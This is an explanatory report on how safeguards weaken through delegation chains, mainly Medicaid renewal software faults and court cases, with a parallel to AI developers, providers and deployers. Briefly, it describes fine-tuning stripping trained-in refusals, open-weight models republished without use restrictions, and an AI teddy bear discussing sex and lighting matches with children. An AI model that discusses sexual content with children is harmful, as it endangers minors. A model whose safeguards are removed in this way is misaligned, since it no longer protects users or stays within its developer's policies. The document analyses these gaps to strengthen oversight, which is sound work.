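# How Safeguards Weaken as AI Deployment Passes from Rule-Makers to Implementers

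## What is a delegation chain, and when has a safeguard weakened in one?

A delegation chain is the sequence of bodies between the one that sets a safeguard and the person it protects. A safeguard is a requirement or technical measure meant to prevent harm, such as a rule, a human check, a right of appeal, or a refusal that a developer has built into an AI model. An implementer is anyone who has to put into practice a safeguard that someone else set. Governments have delivered benefits through such chains for decades. Much of the AI industry now works this way too, since a few developers train the models that many other companies build into products.

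The older case is Medicaid, the US programme that pays for the health care of people with low incomes or disabilities. Federal rules require each state to renew a person's coverage from data it already holds whenever those data are enough. Families encounter that rule only through a contractor's code, and GAO (2024), Congress's audit office, reported that 29 states had failed to run the check person by person, as the rule requires. In the newer case, OpenAI's usage policy forbids any use of its services that endangers or sexualises minors, but a child encounters that policy only through the product a toy maker ships. In November 2025 OpenAI suspended the maker of an AI teddy bear that had discussed sex and lighting matches, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). In both cases, someone other than the rule-maker built the system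 that the family or child used.

### The Medicaid chain

Congress passes the statute, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, turns it into regulations and guidance and checks that states follow them. CMS enforces the rules mainly with money. In *Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal at the Individual Level* (2023), a letter to the states, it threatened those that did not fix a fault with corrective action plans, civil penalties and the loss of extra federal funds, and it offered to pay 90 percent of the cost of approved repairs. But CMS has limited information about what states do. It relies heavily on data that states report, talks with their officials and complaints from advocates, and the Government Accountability Office found that it had missed violations of long-standing renewal rules, many of which began before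 the pandemic.

Each state names one agency to run or supervise its Medicaid programme, which creates what CMS (2021) calls "a single point of responsibility and accountability". Under the federal regulation *Single State agency* (eCFR), that agency may delegate eligibility decisions only to another government body with merit-based staffing. It must supervise that body, and only its own officials may make policy. A software company therefore has no formal authority over who qualifies. Yet *Democrats Demand Tougher Standards for Companies Running Medicaid Systems* (Liss and Pradhan, 2026) reports that only a handful of states operate their own eligibility system, the software that works out who qualifies. Most rely on contractors, chiefly Deloitte, to build and run it.

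That software contains a good deal of policy. USDS's *The Shape of Eligibility Systems*, a guide from the federal government's digital service, describes how these systems usually work. A scheduled program gathers data on everyone whose coverage is about to run out. Filters remove some people, or whole households, from automatic handling. A "rules engine" tests the rest against the eligibility criteria and returns a label such as "ex parte renewal" or "manual renewal". Another program, a "reaper job", finds people who have not answered a request for information in time and disenrolls them. A filter added as a precaution can therefore keep a case from reaching a rule that the engine would have applied correctly. USDS most often found that a state's system had begun as a copy of another state's, and that the two had since diverged and developed different bugs.

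State caseworkers can correct a file, extend coverage or end it, though Fergusson (2023), in *Outsourced & Automated*, argues that automated tools take discretion away from them. Contractors' call-centre staff see less of the file. In some states, county offices administer eligibility under state supervision, which adds another link to the chain. The California Health Care Foundation (2026) has examined this arrangement. The enrollee sees letters, forms and perhaps a web page, but not the filters or the rules.

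Renewal involves all these links, and for most people it has happened once a year. The agency must first attempt an ex parte renewal, which means using data it already holds, such as state wage records, without asking the person for anything. CustomsMobile's *Periodic renewal of Medicaid eligibility*, a mirror of the federal code, shows that this duty was still in force in August 2026. If the data are insufficient, the agency sends a form, may ask only for what it needs, and must give most people at least 30 days to reply. Someone who does not reply can lose coverage without being found ineligible, which is called a procedural disenrollment. By late August 2023, after states had resumed renewals following a pandemic pause on disenrollment, 74 percent of more than 5.5 million disenrollments were procedural, according to figures from the health research group KFF in Disability Scoop's *Feds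 Warn Medicaid Programs Against Wrongly Dropping Beneficiaries*. Some of those people no longer qualified, but the figure does not show how many.

The agency must also send written notice of any eligibility decision, in plain language, under the notice rules in the eCFR. A person who disagrees can ask for a fair hearing, in which the state reviews its decision, generally within 90 days.

### The AI chain

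The developer that trains a model controls its design, training data and built-in safety measures (Teichmann, 2026, *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*). The developer usually also writes a usage policy, a binding list of prohibited uses and of requirements users must meet in sensitive uses.

Many models run only on the servers of an API provider, which may be the model's developer or a cloud platform that hosts it. Customers send requests over the internet and get the model's output back. Because all this traffic passes through its machines, the provider can record it, block some of it or close an account. In Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*, OpenAI said that its rules apply to every developer using its API and that it monitors and enforces them. But a provider may learn little from a request about the product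 it came from, such as how old the user is or whether a human reviews the answer.

The deployer, the organisation that puts a model into a product or service for others, decides those matters. It chooses the purpose, the audience and the human checks. Teichmann, following the EU's AI Act, calls such a company an integrator and keeps "deployer" for the hospital or bank that uses the finished system. The user sees the product and may not know whose model is inside it.

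Other models are open-weight, meaning that their developers publish the parameters, the numbers set by training, and anyone can download, run and alter them. The developer then cannot see how people use the copies and cannot recall them. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data to adapt it to a task, such as legal advice. It can alter the parameters that hold the model's trained-in safeguards, including any tendency to refuse harmful requests. Some API providers also offer fine-tuning, but they run it on their own servers and keep some control over the result. Teichmann explains that the EU Act relaxes some duties for developers of open models because they have given up control, and that the burden moves to whoever deploys the model. It is still unclear how far a fine-tuner must change a model before the law treats them as the provider of a new one.

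Information about a model's limits passes down this chain in documents. Under the Act, developers must describe their models' testing and weaknesses to the companies that build on them, and those companies write instructions for the organisations that use a high-risk system. Each handover depends on the quality of the earlier documents. Failures can be reported back up the chain through logs. Teichmann's scheme divides the duties according to what each company controls, can foresee, gains from and is capable of doing. It has no equivalent of the single state agency, which is responsible for eligibility decisions even when another body makes them.

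### Text, built-in measures and later checks

Safeguards in both chains come in three kinds, each vulnerable in a different way. The first kind is duties written into regulations, usage policies or contracts. The text is easy to pass on unchanged, but it prevents nothing until somebody acts on it.

Other safeguards are built into code or a model's parameters. They work without anyone having to remember them, as long as nobody alters them, and they fix in place one implementer's reading of the requirement. Code is easier for an outsider to inspect than parameters are. A rules engine can record which rules it evaluated for each person and what it found, and USDS treats such a log as essential. A trained-in refusal has no line of code to read, so auditors mostly have to test for it by sending the model requests.

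The remaining kind of safeguard is a check after the event, such as an appeal, an audit or a provider's monitoring of its traffic. These checks can catch failures that nobody foresaw, but something has to trigger them. A fair hearing starts only if the enrollee receives the notice, understands it and objects. A provider can monitor only the traffic that passes through its own servers.

A protection often exists in all three forms. The duty to attempt an ex parte renewal, for example, is written in a regulation, coded into a state's software, and backed by notices and hearings. One form can fail while the others hold, so it matters which form a piece of evidence is about.

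### Four signs that a safeguard has weakened

Harm alone is a poor measure of weakening, because people can be harmed even when everyone carries out a safeguard faithfully, and a broken safeguard can go a long time without hurting anyone. Four signs are easier to observe.

The simplest way a safeguard weakens is that an implementer drops the requirement. GAO reported that 26 states did not attempt ex parte renewal for certain groups, such as people with disabilities or those over 65. In some of those states, the files were in old systems that could not access the necessary data. In the AI chain, a company would similarly drop a requirement if it republished an open-weight model without its original use restrictions.

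A requirement can also survive implementation but change its meaning, as when a duty towards each individual becomes a test of the household. In *Technological Due Process*, the legal scholar Danielle Citron argued that programmers "inevitably alter established rules" when they turn them into code, and that the public, elected officials and the courts cannot review the changes. "Inevitably" is a strong word, and some alterations are harmless. USDS gives a more specific reason for the harmful ones. Many systems store eligibility by household, so the database cannot represent a family in which the child qualifies and the parent does not.

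In other cases, the requirement remains in the rules but nobody enforces it. In Ohio, state data showed a growing number of fair hearings running past the 90-day limit, although the right to a hearing had not changed. The state traced the delays mainly to problems in one county. For AI, Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* reports that the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, concluded that leading AI companies do little to police what paying developers build, but OpenAI says it monitors and enforces its rules. Settling that dispute requires records of what the company looked for and what it did when it found something, because a policy's wording doesn't show whether it is enforced.

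The last sign is that outsiders can no longer check the safeguard. Fergusson found that vendors routinely use trade secret law and contract terms to keep the workings of government systems private, which leaves agencies and the people affected without the information they need to correct errors. Outsiders also have no access to a modified open-weight model on a private machine. The safeguard may still be working in such cases, so this sign is weaker evidence than the others. It still counts because an implementer's own assurance is less reliable than it seems. For example, CMS officials told GAO that some states had mistakenly believed their systems complied with the ex parte rule.

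A safeguard does not weaken when the upper body meant to leave the lower one a choice. A 2025 law makes Medicaid coverage for many adults depend on work or similar activity from January 2027, and it lets states excuse people in hardship, for example after a natural disaster or during a hospital stay. Tolbert, Diana and colleagues (2026), in *An Early Look at Policy Decisions as States Get Ready to Implement*, found that 26 states planned to adopt all four optional exceptions, while Indiana and Iowa planned to adopt none. Indiana's plan may leave an enrollee worse off, but it does not weaken a safeguard, because Congress made the exceptions optional.

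It also matters who was supposed to make the choice. A predictive tool that scores Medicaid enrollees needs a cutoff, which determines how many eligible people lose coverage and how many ineligible people keep it. In an article summarised by Stanford Health Policy's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout*, the health policy researchers Michelle Mello and Himaja Nagireddy argue that states, not vendors, should set the cutoff. If a state simply accepts the vendor's default, a decision that belonged to a public agency has passed one link down the chain to the vendor.

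Some cases are hard to classify. In early 2026, states were planning system changes while they waited for CMS to define who is "medically frail" and so exempt from the work requirement. A state that guessed wrong in those months had not departed from a definition, because CMS had not yet issued one.

### Why rule-based software belongs in the comparison

Most Medicaid eligibility systems use no machine learning; they are rule-based programs that apply criteria written by people. Digital Government Hub quotes the consultancy McKinsey describing "automated rules" as the core of the integrated systems that handle Medicaid and other benefits. The term "AI" is used inconsistently, which blurs the distinction between these programs and machine learning. In *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization*, Jones and Rogers (2026) distinguish an algorithm, a set of rules that someone applies to data,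 from AI, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. Fergusson calls any system that automates a process an "AI system", including those that work like flowcharts, so his findings about government AI are largely about ordinary software.

Six states told Tolbert and colleagues that they plan to use AI to process documents, match data and support staff as they introduce the work requirement. Some states are also rolling out AI-assisted chatbots that answer enrollees' questions about eligibility, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026).

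Older rule-based systems are still relevant to how requirements survive delegation because the handover is much the same. One person writes a requirement, another has to restate it in a form that a machine can execute, and a third has to notice if the restatement is wrong. These systems ought to be the easy case, because anyone with access can trace a decision rule by rule and the same data always produce the same answer. When a requirement is lost even there, the opacity of neural networks cannot be the cause. But a rules engine has no trained-in tendencies, so Medicaid's record does not show whether a model's refusals survive fine-tuning.

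## How did a federal rule about individuals become household-level code in 29 states?

Medicaid's renewal rule applies to each person separately, but in more than half the states the software applied it to whole households. A federal regulation, 42 CFR 435.916, requires states to try an ex parte renewal first. *Medicaid Program; Eligibility Changes Under the Affordable Care Act of 2010*, the rule that introduced this approach, took effect in January 2014.

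The faulty systems checked whether they could renew everyone in a household at once. If they lacked enough data to renew even one member, they sent a form with questions about every member. If nobody returned it, they removed the whole household, including members the state already had enough information to renew. CMS described this pattern in its August 2023 letter to the states, some of which had by then been disenrolling people for almost five months.

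### One family, two versions of the code

CMS attached a worked example to the letter. Maria is 35 and lives with her son John, who is 4. According to state data, their income is 200 percent of the federal poverty level, a benchmark that rises with family size. In their state, the Medicaid income limit is 133 percent for adults and 210 percent for children.

| Step | Testing each person | Testing the household |
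|---|---|---|
| The state checks its data | Income is 200 percent of the poverty level | Income is 200 percent of the poverty level |
| It applies the limits | John is under 210 and passes; Maria is over 133 and does not | Maria does not pass, so the household does not pass |
| It acts on the result | It renews John and sends Maria a form about her own eligibility | It sends a form about both of them |
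| No form comes back | Maria loses coverage; John keeps his | Maria and John both lose coverage |

The correct version of the software compares the family's income with John's limit and, separately, with Maria's. The household version renews the family only if its income is within every member's limit, which in effect holds John, a four-year-old, to the adult limit of 133 percent. John could still keep his coverage if Maria returned the form, but she no longer qualifies herself and may see little reason to reply.

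Even when the state tests each person separately, new information about Maria's income can change John's coverage. If her form shows an income of 230 percent, the state has to review his eligibility. John is then over the Medicaid limit and moves to the Children's Health Insurance Program (CHIP), which in this state covers children up to 250 percent. But a missing form from Maria is never a reason to end his coverage.

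The error could also affect families in which everyone's income was low enough to qualify. In another of CMS's examples, Martin, Tina and their daughter Susie have an income at 90 percent of the poverty level, but the state can't confirm some other fact about Martin from its data. The state should renew Tina and Susie at once and write only to Martin, but a household test puts all three at risk of losing coverage.

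Children were still the most exposed, because every state sets a higher income limit for them than for adults. *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility, Enrollment, and Renewal Policies* (Brooks, Tolbert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median limit for children in January 2026 was 255 percent, while the median for parents was 138 percent in states that have expanded Medicaid and 40 percent in the rest. A family with an enrolled parent and an income between the two limits always fails the household test. During the pandemic, states could not remove a parent whose income had risen, so there were probably more such families on the rolls.

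### How many people lost coverage

CMS gave the states two weeks to examine their systems and report back. CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023), published on 21 September, announced that 30 states had the fault and that nearly 500,000 people would regain coverage. According to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *CMS Takes Swift Action to Require States to Address Medicaid Auto-Renewal Errors*, the 30 included the District of Columbia, and Nevada and Pennsylvania had each identified more than 100,000 affected people.

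GAO's *Medicaid Eligibility* (2024) later reported lower totals of 29 states and about 420,000 eligible people who temporarily lost coverage. One of the 29 states corrected the problem before removing anyone. Among the others, the number of people reinstated varied widely, from fewer than 5,000 in each of 15 states to more than 50,000 in each of two.

The September count was preliminary, and at least one state, Georgia, was still working out how many people it had removed. GAO's total comes from later CMS data on the people states had actually reinstated by January 2024. That would explain the smaller number of people, and probably the shorter list of states too. CMS has since adopted the lower figures, and they are the better ones to use.

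Even the later total depends on states' reviews of their own systems. Texas and Florida both told CMS that they tested each person individually. Texas's statement may have been accurate but uninformative, because automatic renewals there were "barely happening at all", according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families. A state that rarely runs the automatic check will rarely make the household error, but it sends more families a renewal form.

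The total also leaves out anyone who lost coverage this way before the pandemic. Some of the faulty code may well predate the pandemic, in which case it would have removed eligible children from coverage then too.

States had to backdate the restored coverage to the day it ended and tell people how to get unpaid medical bills covered, though backdating could not help any family that had put off seeing a doctor. If a state could not quickly work out which members of a household the error had affected, CMS told it to reinstate the whole household.

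### Why the systems were wrong

GAO reported two other widespread faults. Twenty-six states skipped ex parte renewal for certain groups, and 19 did not let everyone return the renewal form by mail, phone, online and in person, as required. The household error and the skipped renewals send forms to people who should not need them, and a missing return option makes those forms harder to send back. Arizona, for example, had no online renewal for people in long-term care, and assigned call-centre staff to help them while it built a portal.

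GAO reported three causes of the states' failures, and they account for different faults. Old software mainly accounts for the skipped checks. CMS officials attributed most of the problems they identified in early 2023 to the limits of existing systems. In the short term, for instance, New York could not make the larger changes it needed, so it adjusted its procedures instead.

The household error had more to do with states not knowing they were breaking the rule. Illinois officials told GAO that the state had not read federal guidance as requiring a review of each person, so its systems reviewed households. On that account, the software did what the state wanted, and a tester who compared the code with the state's specification would have found nothing wrong, because the mistake was in the specification. CMS officials said that staff turnover made such mistakes harder for states to notice.

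The remaining cause dates from the start of the emergency in early 2020, when some states rushed through changes to stop their systems from disenrolling anyone. These changes included manual overrides on individual cases. When renewals resumed in 2023, some of those overrides prevented the software from running ex parte reviews, which exposed some people to needless paperwork. CMS officials described only a few such cases.

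None of this fully explains why so many states made the same mistake about households. The household-based databases and copied systems that USDS found may be part of the reason. A misreading in one state could plausibly have spread to others whose officials had never considered the question, but GAO did not trace the error from state to state.

### Was the rule ever clear?

West Virginia's Medicaid director said the rule had never been clear. If that is right, much of the fault belongs to CMS, which wrote the rule, and the states interpreted it as best they could.

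The wording gives the complaint some support. The regulation, in the copy on CustomsMobile, requires a decision "based on reliable information contained in the individual's account". It contains no instruction for a household in which one member passes and another does not. When CMS set out its case in 2023, it had to rely on the singular, emphasising the words "the individual's". Other parts of the process do treat the family as a unit. States count household income, and they may process members' renewals together and send them a single notice. A programmer could easily make the mistake of treating the decision itself as a household one too.

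A neighbouring section of the code, 435.911 in the eCFR, is harder to misread. It requires the agency to provide Medicaid to "each such individual whose household income is at or below" the limit that applies to them. The agency therefore uses the household's income to decide each person's eligibility. Separate limits for children would also make little sense if a parent's result decided the child's. Roughly 20 states did not report the fault, which suggests that an agency could read the rule correctly, even if some of their assurances were mistaken.

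The director's complaint therefore shifts some of the blame to the federal level, though more for poor checking than for poor drafting. Unclear wording can explain how a household test got into a system, but not why it lasted until 2023 under a rule that took effect in 2014. Either CMS or the states could have caught the error by running a family like Maria's through the software. CMS did review state systems, but its officials told GAO that they had since worked to align those reviews better with the eligibility rules. In March 2023 the agency had required 36 states to adopt workarounds for other renewal faults, but it learned of the household error only later. The states ran the systems and could see the forms going out.

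### Errors in both directions

The household test renews people only if everyone in the household passes, so it can wrongly remove eligible people but never renews someone who would fail alone. Other faults in eligibility systems had different effects, and some kept ineligible people enrolled.

In Texas, CMS found that about 100,000 eligible people had lost coverage because of system errors. The software disenrolled some of them without processing the renewal forms they had returned, and it miscalculated how long some women's coverage should last after childbirth. In California, a defect kept the state from ending coverage for about 175,000 people on time. CMS officials told GAO that both problems had been resolved.

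These cases count against the idea that states or contractors had simply built their systems to reduce enrollment. The two kinds of error still do different harm. Keeping an ineligible person enrolled costs public money, while removing an eligible one can interrupt treatment. The errors also come to light differently. CMS learned of the Texas removals from outside groups, but a person who keeps coverage by mistake has little reason to report it.

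The Texas problem with unprocessed forms could still occur in other states. Brooks and colleagues found that 44 states had systems that automatically closed a case when no renewal information had arrived by the deadline or shortly after. Only 38 states had a process to flag returned documents and hold those cases open, up from 33 a year earlier. At least six states therefore closed cases automatically without that protection.

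### What CMS has required since 2023

In its August 2023 letter, CMS told states with the fault to stop the affected procedural disenrollments, restore coverage and repair their systems. Until the repair was ready, states could check each household member by hand, suspend renewals or extend people's coverage for up to 12 months. By April 2024 every state with the household fault had some protection, but some still relied on staff to review each person by hand. CMS officials told GAO that software changes take time, may require a new procurement and can harm enrollees in unexpected ways.

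In *State Compliance with Medicaid and CHIP Renewal Requirements by December 31, 2026* (Tsai, 2024), CMS then required every state to assess its compliance with the renewal rules by the end of 2024. A state with faults also had to submit a plan to fix them, report on it every six months and comply fully by the end of 2026. CMS would keep holding off on enforcement against states with known faults only if they took part.

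CMS's form for this exercise, *Assessment and Plan for Compliance with Federal Medicaid and CHIP Renewal Requirements*, lists individual-level ex parte renewal first. In 2023, a state that believed its system was sound could sign a statement saying so. CMS's *Evidence Demonstrating Compliance with Regulatory Requirements* now requires proof as well. This is an improvement because many states had sincerely believed their systems were sound when they were not.

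The law changed while states were making these repairs. In July 2025 Congress barred CMS until October 2034 from enforcing its 2024 amendments to several eligibility rules, including the renewal regulation. In March 2026, CMS's *Implementation of "Eligibility Redeterminations"* (2026) told states that they still had to decide each person's eligibility individually, and cited the 2023 text. Three months later, CMS's *Medicaid Program Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026) concluded that the ban had left no enforceable renewal regulation to cite. CMS therefore restored the older text, effective 31 July 2026. The words about "the individual" are the same in both versions, so the duty never changed, but its legal force was in doubt for about a year.

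In early December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline, there appears to be no public tally of how many of the 29 states have permanently replaced the household test. Tsai had said that CMS intended to post the approved plans. The agency still publishes monthly renewal results, as in CMS's *April 2026* snapshot (2026), but it counts children who lose coverage over a parent's missing form together with all other procedural disenrollments, so the totals cannot show how many states have made the change. The strongest public evidence on the repairs is still GAO's from April 2024, when some states had permanent fixes and others had workarounds.

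The same systems must also handle new rules in January 2027. KFF's *CMS Announces Optional 6-Month Delay for Enforcing Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026) explains that CMS will let states delay removing otherwise eligible people who do not show that they meet the work requirement. The delay does not fix the renewal code. Most adults in the expansion group will need renewal every six months, while their children stay on a yearly cycle. CMS has told states that they may not shorten or lengthen anyone's coverage period to realign a family's renewal dates, so a system that still treats the household as one case will often have no single renewal date to use.

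## Why did known faults in contractor-built Medicaid systems last for years?

Many of the states that renewed Medicaid by household did not know they were breaking the rule. Ignorance explains much less in Tennessee and Florida, where officials had known of other faults, or had heard critics describe them, for years. Federal judges heard sworn testimony about these faults in both states. In *A.M.C. v. Smith* (August 2024), the judge found that Tennessee had kept ending disabled people's coverage although it knew its software was assessing them incorrectly. In *Chianne D. v. Harris* (January 2026), another judge held that Florida's termination letters were unclear enough to violate the Constitution.

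Deloitte built Tennessee's eligibility system and maintains Florida's. Both systems are rule-based, so machine learning played no part in these faults.

### What Tennessee knew about its software

Tennessee set out to buy a new eligibility system in 2012 and launched it across the state in 2019. The systems it replaced could not make decisions automatically, while the new one often approved people overnight. The *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee acknowledges that the new system works as intended for hundreds of thousands of people.

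The system worked badly for people who had once received Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal cash benefit for people with low incomes who are disabled, blind or over 65. Some people who lose SSI keep their right to Medicaid because the rules ignore part of the income that disqualified them. For example, an adult who became disabled before 22 may lose SSI when a parent retires or dies and Social Security starts paying benefits on the parent's work record. Medicaid must disregard those benefits. The software relied on a marker in federal data to identify people in this category, known as "disabled adult children", but it did not load the markers properly. Until 2020 staff had to look for them by hand in another part of the system, and they did not always do so.

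Michael Hill was one of the people affected. When Tennessee moved his records into the new system in January 2019, the conversion put him in the wrong category, a similar one that disregards less income. The software then calculated that he earned too much for it. His sister appealed in May, and in June lawyers at the Tennessee Justice Center sent the state information showing which category he belonged in. The state ended his coverage anyway in September, while his appeal was open, and restored it in October after the lawyers called. It moved him to the right category in April 2020, nearly eleven months after the notice that began the dispute.

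The judge found that the defects behind this case affected the whole system, that the state knew about them, and that it was "lethargic in its response". The dates of the repairs support that finding.

| Fault in Tennessee's process | Repair | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The state relied on faulty federal data showing that some people had stopped receiving SSI | Staff began asking the Social Security Administration to confirm it | 2020 |
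| Termination notices cited 95 pages of rules | The state replaced the citation | December 2022 |
| The software did not properly load markers for disabled adult children, widows and widowers | The state began loading them properly | April 2023 |
| Questionnaires did not ask about past SSI | The state added questions | September 2023 |

The pandemic explains some of the delay. Tennessee suspended most disenrollments from March 2020 until April 2023, so the faults did less damage in those years. But the suspension gave the state three years to fix the faults before they could hurt many people again. The state began loading the markers properly only in the month that disenrollments resumed, and it added the questions about SSI five months later, shortly before the trial.

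The judge concluded that Tennessee had violated the Americans with Disabilities Act, because the errors had kept disabled people from benefits they were entitled to. But the plaintiffs failed to show that the state's in-person help was inadequate, and the judge excluded their disability expert, in part because the expert seemed to have considered only material the plaintiffs had selected. Similarly, the individual stories at trial are good evidence of how the system failed, but not of how often it did.

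### Who answers for the contractor's code

Tennessee argued that its software was designed to check people against every eligibility category before ending their coverage. When a result was wrong, the state blamed inaccurate data, staff mistakes or some other defect. By this reasoning, the safeguard was intact because the software was designed correctly.

The judge rejected the distinction, writing that the state could not separate itself from its software or its workers and that "their errors and mistakes are ultimately TennCare's errors and mistakes". TennCare is Tennessee's Medicaid programme. A right to be considered for every category does little to help people if the software can't recognise who belongs in some of them.

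The evidence about who made the decisions also counted against the state. Kimberly Hagan, its director of member services, had the final say over the system's design, and she still decides on updates. Deloitte wrote the code and maintains it under contract. That division helps Deloitte, because a public official chose what the software should do and which repairs came first. But Deloitte was not a defendant, so the judge did not have to decide whether the company had done its own work badly.

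In January 2024 the National Health Law Program and other advocacy groups asked the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, to investigate Deloitte itself over the eligibility system it runs for Texas. Their claims are allegations, unlike the Tennessee court's findings, which followed a trial. Liss and Pradhan reported that in October 2026 Democratic senators called for tougher standards for the companies that run these systems.

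Making the state answerable helps enrollees, who have no contract with Deloitte and no way of knowing whether a bad decision began with a programmer, a caseworker or a policy official. They need only show that the agency got it wrong. But the agency must then get the fault repaired, and it may have other priorities.

### Waiting in the queue

In Tennessee, a simple fix to Medicaid termination notices waited for years. Federal rules require each notice to cite the specific regulation behind the decision, which lets an enrollee or a lawyer look it up and check whether the state applied it correctly. Tennessee instead sent more than 179,000 people notices that cited its entire 95-page chapter of eligibility rules.

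Hagan testified that the state could not give precise citations when the system launched because it was rewriting the rules. The state finished the rewrite in August 2019 but kept the general citation for more than three years. Hagan said other changes to the system had seemed more urgent.

This is a reasonable way to run a software project. If officials have to choose between correcting a citation and correcting an error that ends people's coverage, they should correct the error. But Tennessee was slow to fix both. The problem with the disability markers, which did cause people to lose coverage, lasted several months longer than the bad citation.

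Every change also had to go through the contractor, Deloitte, which makes the system's regular updates and enhancements. Even when a state official understood a fault, the repair still needed a work order, which joined a queue with the others. The judge postponed deciding whether Tennessee could afford to comply with an injunction, and his ruling does not estimate the cost of the repairs. Cost alone probably does not explain the delays, since some states were slow to repair the household renewal fault even when federal money was available.

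Repairs to defective notices are especially easy to postpone. Hospitals will soon complain if an official delays a repair to the payment system, but someone who receives a letter with a useless citation probably won't know that the law entitled them to a better one.

### How Florida's letters lost the reason for the decision

Florida decides Medicaid eligibility on a mainframe dating from 1991. The state has since connected other programs to it, and the system now has 28 applications and components. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Findings of Fact & Conclusions of Law* (2026) explains in detail how the system produces a termination letter.

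For each person, the software first works out whose income counts. This depends largely on who claims whom as a tax dependent, so the group may differ from the people who live together. The software then adds up the group's income, subtracts certain amounts and compares the result with the limit for the person's category, such as children or pregnant women.

If the person's income is too high for Medicaid, the caseworker sees the failed result and presses enter. The software then tests the person for Medically Needy, a different programme that provides coverage only in months when someone has run up enough medical bills. In the process, it deletes the Medicaid calculation. The underlying data stay in the system, but the calculation kept on file is the one for Medically Needy, which does not include the Medicaid income limit. Both calculations include a figure called "countable net income",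 but the amounts differ because the two programmes subtract different sums.

That night another program collects the day's decisions and groups those addressed to the same person, including decisions about several children or about food assistance. A template then turns each group into a single letter. This was apparently meant to spare families multiple letters, but the judge thought the evidence showed "the fallacy of that logic".

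Maria Joseph, a pregnant hospice nurse, received one of these letters four days before the ruling. The eight-page letter, described in Florida Trib's *Florida said it couldn't fix confusing Medicaid notices* (2026), denied her family food assistance, enrolled them in a programme that required $9,198 in medical costs each month, and gave her unborn baby a Medicaid number. Only the line "Maria Joseph Ineligible", in another section, indicated that her own coverage was ending. She found out from her midwife and missed an ultrasound while waiting for the state to restore her coverage.

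The deleted calculation helps explain the poor letters, but the state still had the income data and the published limits, so it could have recalculated the figures and printed them.

### Florida's defence of the letters

Florida argued that the Constitution does not require this much detail. The Florida Health Justice Project, one of the groups that brought the case, reports in *FHJP Court Victory* (2026) that the state said the public is presumed to know the law, and that anyone who wanted the facts of their own case could call or visit an office. The state's *Motion to Stay Injunction Pending Appeal* (2026) added that Florida had been sending these notices for 35 years.

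A letter can reasonably leave out some of Medicaid's complicated income rules, since explaining them all would make it unreadable, but Florida's other sources were no better. Its main public guide to the income limits is a table with a column headed "Family Size", which actually refers to the group whose income counts. For years, the table's title did not indicate that the amounts were monthly. The judge wrote that she understood the table only after hearing a good deal of testimony about it. She also found that one instruction in the state's policy manual described the calculation incorrectly.

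Calling was not a reliable alternative. Avery, DeBriere and colleagues, lawyers for the organisations behind the lawsuit, summarise the findings about the call centre in *Case Explainer* (2026). Callers often waited more than an hour, the system blocked 54 percent of calls, and some people who got through received wrong answers. Kimber Taylor had recently given birth, so she and her baby were entitled to keep their coverage whatever she earned. Her letter gave no reason for ending the coverage, and the call centre told her she made too much money. She believed this and ended up with medical bills that Medicaid should have covered.

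The court decided that a Florida notice must make clear whose coverage is ending and why. When the reason is income, the notice must include the household size and income the state used, the person's category, and the limit that applied.

### Appeals that did not expose the errors

Appeals are one of the few ways a state can learn that its software is wrong. When a notice hides the basis for a decision, the enrollee has less reason to appeal, and the state has less reason to suspect the software.

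In Florida, for example, one of the databases the state uses to check income lists gross pay, but some deductions, such as health insurance premiums taken from wages before tax, should not count as income. Florida expected applicants to report these deductions, but until December 2023 its application did not ask about them. Applicants had to know the rule already and type the information into a comment box. A family could lose coverage because the state counted these deductions as income, and would have had little chance of noticing the error without seeing the income figure.

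Florida pointed out that the plaintiffs had proved only four wrongful terminations out of about four million cases. That is a fair objection to estimating an error rate from the four families, but it doesn't show that the system was accurate. The judge was convinced of a significant risk of error throughout the process. Lynn Hearn, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, told Florida Trib that she had seen no sign during the lawsuit that the state regularly audited its decisions. If it didn't, the state did not know its error rate. A small number of complaints would be weak evidence of accuracy, because the letters made it so difficult to complain.

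In Tennessee, some people never received the letters. While moving records to the new system, the state merged DiJuana Davis's family with another family that had the same case number, then sent her mail to the wrong address. When nobody answered, the software ended coverage for Davis and her five children. The Tennessee court found that the state could not identify the families it had sorted wrongly and relied on them to appeal or reapply. These included families whose letters had gone to the wrong address.

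Davis discovered the loss when she called. A representative wrongly told her that she could only reapply. Reapplying can restore coverage without requiring anyone to ask why it ended. She appealed a few days later, and in October 2019 the state admitted its mistake and backdated her coverage. By then she was pregnant and could no longer have surgery the state had already approved. The judge found that the surgery would have prevented significant complications in her pregnancy.

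Other rules made such errors harder to challenge. Tennessee accepted late appeals for good cause, but it generally did not accept an enrollee's word that a notice had never arrived. Its termination notices also did not mention the good-cause exception or the right to have coverage restored by sending missing paperwork within 90 days. Officials feared that people who knew about these protections would put off replying, but the judge found no credible evidence for that fear.

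Even people who appealed on time could be denied a hearing. State lawyers screened appeals for a "valid factual dispute", meaning a disagreement that would change the outcome if the enrollee were right. Federal rules allow a state to refuse a hearing when the sole issue is a change in the law, and Tennessee said its screen removed only people who objected to the law itself. The judge found that it also removed people who thought the state had misapplied the law to them.

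Samantha Turner's appeal shows how the screen could discard evidence of a software defect. Tennessee had covered her, her husband and their baby, but denied coverage to their two older children. When asked for her reasons, she told the call centre that if the three of them qualified, the other two should as well. She didn't know it, but she was describing a symptom of the defect. The system was failing to give children a temporary form of Medicaid automatically when their parents received it. The state sent letters asking what mistake she believed it had made, received no answer by the deadline, and closed both children's appeals without a hearing.

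Tennessee received other warnings. Between March 2019 and October 2022, enrollees filed 88,604 timely appeals about the loss or renewal of coverage. The state settled 74,629 of them, about 84 percent, in the enrollee's favour before any hearing. Another 5,767 appeals that enrollees had not withdrawn got neither a hearing nor a favourable decision.

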